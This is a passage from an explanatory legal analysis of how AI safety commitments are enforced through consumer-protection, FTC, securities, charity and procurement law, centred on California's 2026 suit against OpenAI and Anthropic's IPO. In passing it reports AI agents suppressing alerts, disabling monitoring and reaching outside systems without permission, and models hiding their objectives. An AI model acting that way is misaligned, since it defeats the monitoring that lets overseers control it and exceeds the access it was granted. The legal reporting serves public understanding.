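- It took effect in January 2026, while the complaint discusses assurances that go back years. The UCL generally allows the state to sue over the previous four years.
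- Its ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, and it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.
- OpenAI has a separate framework for complying with state law, and could argue that breaking the Preparedness Framework did not break SB 53.

Pho reported that the state had also concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. The state could still claim that OpenAI broke its framework or lied about it, since the duties to follow the framework and be truthful about it do not depend on the size of the harm. A general consumer law also has a political advantage, because the Trump administration has attacked state laws written specifically for AI and would find it harder to portray an old ban on deception as one of them.

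Bonta may add an SB 53 claim later. The test records and internal messages he is demanding could show whether OpenAI followed the framework the law covers.

### The federal counterpart

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC judges deception by the three-part test in its 1983 policy statement. Like California's test, it does not require proof of intent. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

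The main difference is that California can seek penalties for a first violation, while the FTC usually can't under section 5 alone. The FTC used to ask federal courts to make companies repay what they had gained, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the FTC had used allowed injunctions but not repayment. A lower court had ordered the payday lending business in that case to pay $1.27 billion.

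The FTC can still obtain refunds for consumers by a slower route. It has to win a case before the agency, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can also seek penalties when a company breaks certain rules or does something it knew the FTC had condemned in an earlier case.

Most FTC cases end in a consent order. The company usually admits nothing but accepts conditions that typically last 20 years, such as regular outside assessments and a ban on further misrepresentations. If it breaks the order, it can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid nothing in 2012 when it accepted an order over its privacy promises, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order.

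However, the FTC can set aside an order whenever it chooses. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

### Gateway Learning and changes to a published policy

In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold Hooked on Phonics, a programme that teaches children to read. The company's website had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their consent. In 2003 the company started renting this information to marketers, and then changed its privacy policy to allow it.

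The FTC accused Gateway Learning of deceiving customers while the old promise was still on the website. It also said it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one, even though the company had published the change. Gateway Learning settled, giving up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreeing to get customers' consent before applying any later material change in policy to information it already held.

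The case shows that publishing a new policy does not always release a company from the old one. But its reasoning applies less well to a safety framework, which mostly governs unreleased models, because Gateway Learning's customers had already given the company their information and could not take it back. OpenAI's April 2025 revision would be hard to challenge on this ground, because customers who disliked the new rules could stop using its products.

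Customers who cannot easily leave would have a stronger complaint. A hospital might pay Harrow for three years of service while Harrow's framework promises outside tests of every update. If Harrow deleted the promise six months later and sent the hospital an untested update, the FTC could argue that the hospital had paid for all three years on the old terms. It would have some support from *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC* (1988), in which an appeals court upheld a finding that a pest control company had acted unfairly by raising annual fees that its contracts had fixed for life. Harrow's promise would be harder to enforce if it appeared only in a framework that warned that it could change.

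No court ruled on the FTC's theory in Gateway Learning, and the settlement binds only that company. California's complaint against OpenAI does not depend on the theory, because it alleges that OpenAI contradicted its own statements while they were still in force.

### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The attack therefore cannot have been the original reason for the investigation, though the FTC may have added it to the investigation since.

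Little is public about which statements or practices the FTC is examining, because its investigations are normally confidential. Opening one does not mean the FTC has found a violation. It can demand documents and testimony from the companies, and because it is investigating several developers, it could compare what each promised with what it did. That would partly answer OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. A federal settlement would not automatically end California's case, since the state is enforcing its own law.

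### Would customers take the statements seriously?

OpenAI could argue that some of its assurances were puffery. "Robust" has no fixed meaning, and a company can honestly call its monitoring robust until something gets past it. "Constant oversight" is more precise because it means that someone or something was watching an experiment throughout. "Isolated" is also a factual claim about a computer system. The state's case will be stronger if it quotes dated descriptions of particular controls rather than general statements about responsibility.

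The company could also argue that customers do not care how it tests unreleased models. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI and Altman in June, has an easier argument on this point, because that suit alleges OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe for them. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum, according to PPC Land (2026).

California law recognises that buyers may care about how a company makes its products. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), people sued over locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts or were partly made abroad. The locks worked, but the California Supreme Court held that the label could matter to a buyer. Business customers have a more practical reason to care about OpenAI's testing. A company that gives an AI agent access to its email and files might reasonably want to know whether the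 developer can control its agents in its own laboratory.

### Free speech and the Nike case

OpenAI has already used the First Amendment in another case. On 18 November it asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, arguing that conversations with chatbots are protected speech, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The plaintiffs say OpenAI should have warned the police about a user. The same argument would not help OpenAI much against California, which is suing over what the company said about its own business.

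The closest precedent is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). In the 1990s critics accused Nike of using Asian factories where workers faced low pay and dangerous conditions. Nike denied this in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued under the UCL, alleging that some of these statements were false. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate, which the First Amendment strongly protects.

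The California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three. It held that the statements could be commercial speech, which has no First Amendment protection if it is false or misleading. The court considered three things:

1. The speaker was a company that sold goods.
2. The audience included customers, or people such as reporters who might influence them.
3. The statements were factual claims about the company's own operations, and Nike made them to maintain its sales.

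OpenAI's assurances fit this test fairly well. It sells AI services, customers read its website, and it knows better than anyone how it runs its tests. The ruling does not require a statement to be about product quality, since Nike's factory conditions had no effect on how comfortable its shoes were.

In its ruling, the court assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether Nike had lied. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the free speech question, and Nike settled for $1.5 million, which went to programmes for factory workers. Federal courts have since given business speech more protection in some cases, so OpenAI could ask the U.S. Supreme Court to consider the question again.

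The court in *Kasky* also said that Nike's views on whether companies should be responsible for conditions in foreign factories were not commercial speech. Altman's recommendation of a licensing agency and his later rejection of pre-approval would be protected in the same way. A research paper on why monitoring becomes harder as models improve is closer to science than to advertising, but a statement in it that OpenAI monitored every experiment might still be commercial speech.

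OpenAI probably cannot use the California law that lets defendants ask for early dismissal of suits targeting speech on a public issue, because the law exempts enforcement cases that the attorney general brings in the name of the people.

Developers could reasonably object that such lawsuits punish companies for disclosing problems. The Associated Press reported that the complaint cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that expects its reports to become evidence may publish fewer of them. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring some reports. A developer that discloses its failures promptly is also harder to accuse of hiding them.

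## Promises to investors, donors and attorneys general

Anthropic became a public company on 19 November 2026, three days after California sued OpenAI. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and listed on the Nasdaq. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that the sale raised $81.3 billion and that the first trade was at $111.50. Investors who lose money because of a false statement have stronger legal rights than customers who read the same statement, so Anthropic's safety claims now carry more legal risk.

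### Liability for the prospectus

A company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or omitted a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled.

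Investors who sue over a false statement in a company's registration statement don't have to prove that anyone lied or, in most cases, that they had read the document. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, though it can reduce the damages by proving that the share price fell for other reasons. Directors, the officers who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully.

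If a court found a material falsehood in Anthropic's registration statement, someone who bought at the $83 offering price and sold at $60 before suing could claim up to $23 a share in damages. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first morning and also sold at $60 could claim no more than that, because any amount paid above the offering price doesn't count. The theoretical maximum for the whole offering is the $81.3 billion that investors paid, far more than any likely penalty under SB 53.

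Buyers must also show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). This could be difficult for people who bought Anthropic shares on the exchange. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Once those shares mix with the new ones, a buyer may not be able to tell which kind she owns.

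SEC staff can ask a company to support its claims or explain its risks more fully before it sells shares. Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft registration statement on 1 June, published the filing on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The SEC does not vouch for the filing, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

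### Fraud and promises about the future

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling shares, whether the false statement is in a prospectus, a blog post or an interview. Unlike section 11, it requires investors to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

The rule also protects investors in private companies, but it is easier to use when the company is listed on a stock market. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that investors who buy or sell at the market price rely on the public statements reflected in it. A pension fund that never read a company's safety blog can therefore sue if the blog inflated the share price.

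Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't sue over a company's forecast or plan if the company labels it as such and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbour because investors know less about a company that has never reported publicly. Courts may still find that specific warnings in the prospectus kept a prediction from misleading investors.

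Amodei promised on the first day of trading that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", and that the company would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Lawyers could argue about whether he made that statement in connection with the offering. Even without the safe harbour, an investor would have to show that he didn't mean it, or that it implied something false about what Anthropic was already doing.

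### Opinions and general assurances

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court decided when an opinion in a registration statement can lead to liability under section 11. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts were legal. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, if the opinion includes a false statement of fact, or if the registration statement omits something about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to hear.

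Suppose Harrow, the fictional developer, writes in its prospectus, "We believe our safeguards are adequate." An investor would assume that someone had tested them. If nobody had, or if the head of safety had reported that they failed, the sentence could mislead investors even if the chief executive believed it.

Very general assurances rarely support a claim. Goldman Sachs had told investors that integrity and honesty were at the heart of its business, and shareholders sued after learning of its conflicts of interest over mortgage investments. In 2021 the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how generic such statements are when deciding whether they affected the share price. An appeals court ended the class action in 2023 because the general statements did not match the specific misconduct closely enough. A claim based on a statement like "Safety guides everything we do" would probably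 fail for the same reason, but one based on a statement about tests on a named model might succeed.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its prospectus defines that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But the company also wrote, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

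Anthropic's warnings to investors are long and unusually grave. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also said its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because the models have become better at hiding their objectives.

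These warnings make it harder for an investor to claim that Anthropic promised safe models. They protect a company less if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned investors that security failures could damage its business, but in 2018 it did not tell them that it had found a flaw exposing users' data. An appeals court revived the investors' lawsuit in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic wrote that misaligned behaviour inside the company could result in models "operating outside of our intended controls", when its agents had already reached outside systems without permission. Investors could hardly claim that this wording hid incidents Anthropic had disclosed publicly, but they could more easily make that claim about a serious incident it had not disclosed.

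Anthropic has also kept considerable freedom to change its commitments. It revised its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy again in July 2026, and its *Voluntary commitments* (2026) lists a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside that policy. Investors would have had little reason to expect the scaling policy to stay the same.

Anthropic gave investors commercial reasons to expect that freedom to matter. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), the company described safety work in a September draft as "resource-intensive" and a continuous series of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". The draft did not include how much Anthropic spends on safety. After reading the October filing, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow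 down only if the whole industry did. This was slightly too pessimistic, because Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed its next model. But the delay was about two months, which is a smaller commitment than Amodei's promise to take "as long as is necessary".

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November amendment contained new text on AI safety. A company has a strong reason to correct such passages before the sale, because section 11 applies to the version of the registration statement that takes effect.

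In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, asked Anthropic to pause the offering and deal with the risks themselves first, but he had no power to stop it. The funds had only about $7 million in Anthropic, but according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*, they will automatically buy more once the shares enter the stock indices they track. The funds could then sue as shareholders if false statements cost them money, and public pension funds often lead such cases.

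### One sentence in three places

Suppose Harrow writes, "Outside experts test every new model before we release it." In fact it released two of its last five models without outside tests. It then sells 20 million shares at $80. A month later a newspaper reveals that some models weren't tested by outsiders, and the share price falls to $50.

| Where the sentence appears | Who could sue | What they would have to prove |
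|---|---|---|
| Blog post | State attorneys general and the FTC | The sentence was likely to mislead people about something material |
| Blog post | Customers who lost money because of it | They relied on the sentence and paid for something as a result |
| Blog post | Investors and the SEC, for fraud | Harrow knew the sentence was false or was reckless |
| Safety framework | All of the above, and California's attorney general under SB 53 | For SB 53, Harrow broke its framework by skipping a test |
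| Prospectus | All who could sue over the blog post, and buyers of the new shares under section 11 | For section 11, the sentence was false and material |

If the sentence appeared only in the blog, an investor's case could fail because the employee who wrote it honestly believed it. If it was in the framework when Harrow released the two models, California could seek up to $2 million under SB 53 without proving what anyone believed, but investors could not collect that money. If it was in the prospectus, the buyers could claim $30 a share, or $600 million in total, minus any part of the fall that Harrow showed had another cause.

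Now suppose that Harrow had tested every model when it sold the shares, but dropped the promise six months later and announced the change. Section 11 would give investors no claim over the change, because the prospectus was true when it took effect. Harrow would only have to avoid repeating the old sentence in its next quarterly report. But if Harrow had already decided before the sale to stop the tests, hiding that decision could have made the sentence misleading.

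Securities law also offers no remedy for a broken promise that does not hurt the share price. If investors were pleased that Harrow had released a model early, they would have no loss to recover, however dangerous the model was. The law protects investments, which only sometimes depend on public safety. For this reason, Chakravorti (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI companies should publish a second prospectus on the risks to everyone else.

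### The SEC's cases so far

The SEC has acted against companies for exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in AI models that picked investments, but had not done so. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice systems to drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that its system removed the need for human order-takers, but people were handling most of the orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because Presto was short of money and had cooperated.

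A start-up does not have to be publicly listed to face a fraud claim. In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million from private investors. He had told them that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were doing it by hand.

All of these cases concerned what a product could do at the time. A false claim that experts had tested a model would be similar.

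In 2026 a group of Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's financial interests. At the Musk trial, Molo had shown the court Altman's stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI. Owning such stakes is legal, so to act, the SEC would need evidence that OpenAI or Altman had misled investors about them. A complete account would be easier to get if OpenAI went public. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reported that this was expected in 2027. A prospectus must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director or senior executive has a material interest. Altman would have to sign the registration statement, so an omission could make him personally liable.

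### OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a business that the nonprofit controlled. A charity can't simply hand over its assets to investors, so when OpenAI wanted to restructure the business to let investors own ordinary shares, it needed to satisfy two attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general supervises OpenAI because the nonprofit is incorporated there, and California's does because the nonprofit's charitable assets are there.

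On 28 October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object to the plan, subject to conditions. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on the same day. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, in which the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%. The main safety terms were:

- the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them;
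- on questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders;
- the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, or stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it;
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These promises are harder to revise than a safety framework. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework on its own in April 2025, but if it tried to abolish the committee's power to stop a release, two state officials could object before the change took effect. The terms do not define what counts as safe, so the committee could approve a risky model without breaching them. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, all of the foundation's directors except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico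 Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The arrangement therefore relies heavily on people who oversee both organisations.

Only the two attorneys general can readily enforce these terms. They can sue under their agreements with OpenAI or under their power to supervise charities. Customers and employees are not parties to either agreement. Both attorneys general are elected, so a successor could take less interest in enforcing the terms.

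Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court over the terms of the agreements, and Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit is based on other laws. The agreements mainly govern who makes safety decisions. Evidence from his lawsuit might still help enforce them, for instance if it showed that managers had kept a serious incident from the committee.

Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had concealed risks and used inadequate safeguards, according to Daily Sabah.

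### Musk's lawsuit over the founding mission

Musk, who had donated roughly $38 million to the OpenAI nonprofit in its early years, sued to enforce its founding promises. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to support a charity that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, then turned it into a business that enriched them and its investors.

The main claims at trial were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Under charitable trust law, a charity must use a gift for the purpose for which it accepted the money. In an unjust enrichment claim, the plaintiff asks a court to take back gains that someone has no right to keep. OpenAI answered that it had never promised Musk to remain purely a nonprofit, that he had discussed a for-profit structure himself, and that he was attacking a competitor of xAI.

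On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises to him, because his claims failed on the time limit alone. Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft that year, but Musk did not sue until 2024. Founding promises are often hard to enforce because a company can move away from its mission in several steps, none of which seems decisive at the time. A donor who sues after the first step may have little harm to show, but waiting until the change is obvious may mean missing the deadline to sue.

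Most donors would have struggled to get as far as Musk did. Donors generally have no right to police how a charity spends their money unless the gift came with enforceable conditions. Public officials have clearer authority and more time. California's attorney general generally has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. Bonta's office declined to join Musk's case in 2025, saying it did not see how the suit served the public interest, and negotiated with OpenAI instead.

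Musk's lawsuit made a large amount of evidence public, including the details of Altman's investments. But the concession closest to what Musk wanted came through the attorneys general. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the business.

### Why benefit corporation status gives outsiders little power

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can enforce this duty, so someone harmed by an AI system who isn't a shareholder has no right to enforce it.

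In a listed company, shareholders who want to sue over this balance must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million would have bought about 24,100 Anthropic shares. A pension fund could easily own that many, but it would also have to show more than a poor decision. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, they have no personal conflict of interest, and some person of sound judgement would have approved it.

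Ordinary shareholders can't vote Anthropic's leaders out either. According to The Tech Portal, the founders share 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses four of the seven directors. This could help the company resist investors who want it to cut safety spending, but it also makes the public depend on the trustees and founders to use their power well. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as thezvi observed.

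Outsiders therefore have to rely on other laws. According to Moran, a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

### Government purchasing contracts

A government that buys AI services can make a safety commitment binding without passing a law. Its contract could require outside experts to test each model before officials use it, and bar the developer from weakening its safety framework without the agency's consent. If Harrow signed such a contract and skipped a test, the agency could withhold payment, cancel the contract or sue for its losses. The contract would bind Harrow to this agency even though the company is otherwise free to revise its public framework.

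Companies with federal contracts also risk liability under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes false claims for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. The Justice Department has used the law against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle such a case, which a former employee had brought.

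In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court limited these claims to violations of requirements that are material to the government's decision to pay. If an agency knew that Harrow had skipped its tests and kept paying, Harrow could use this as evidence that the tests were not material.

A government can also use its buying power to press a company to loosen its restrictions. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful military use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reported that in August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and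 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.
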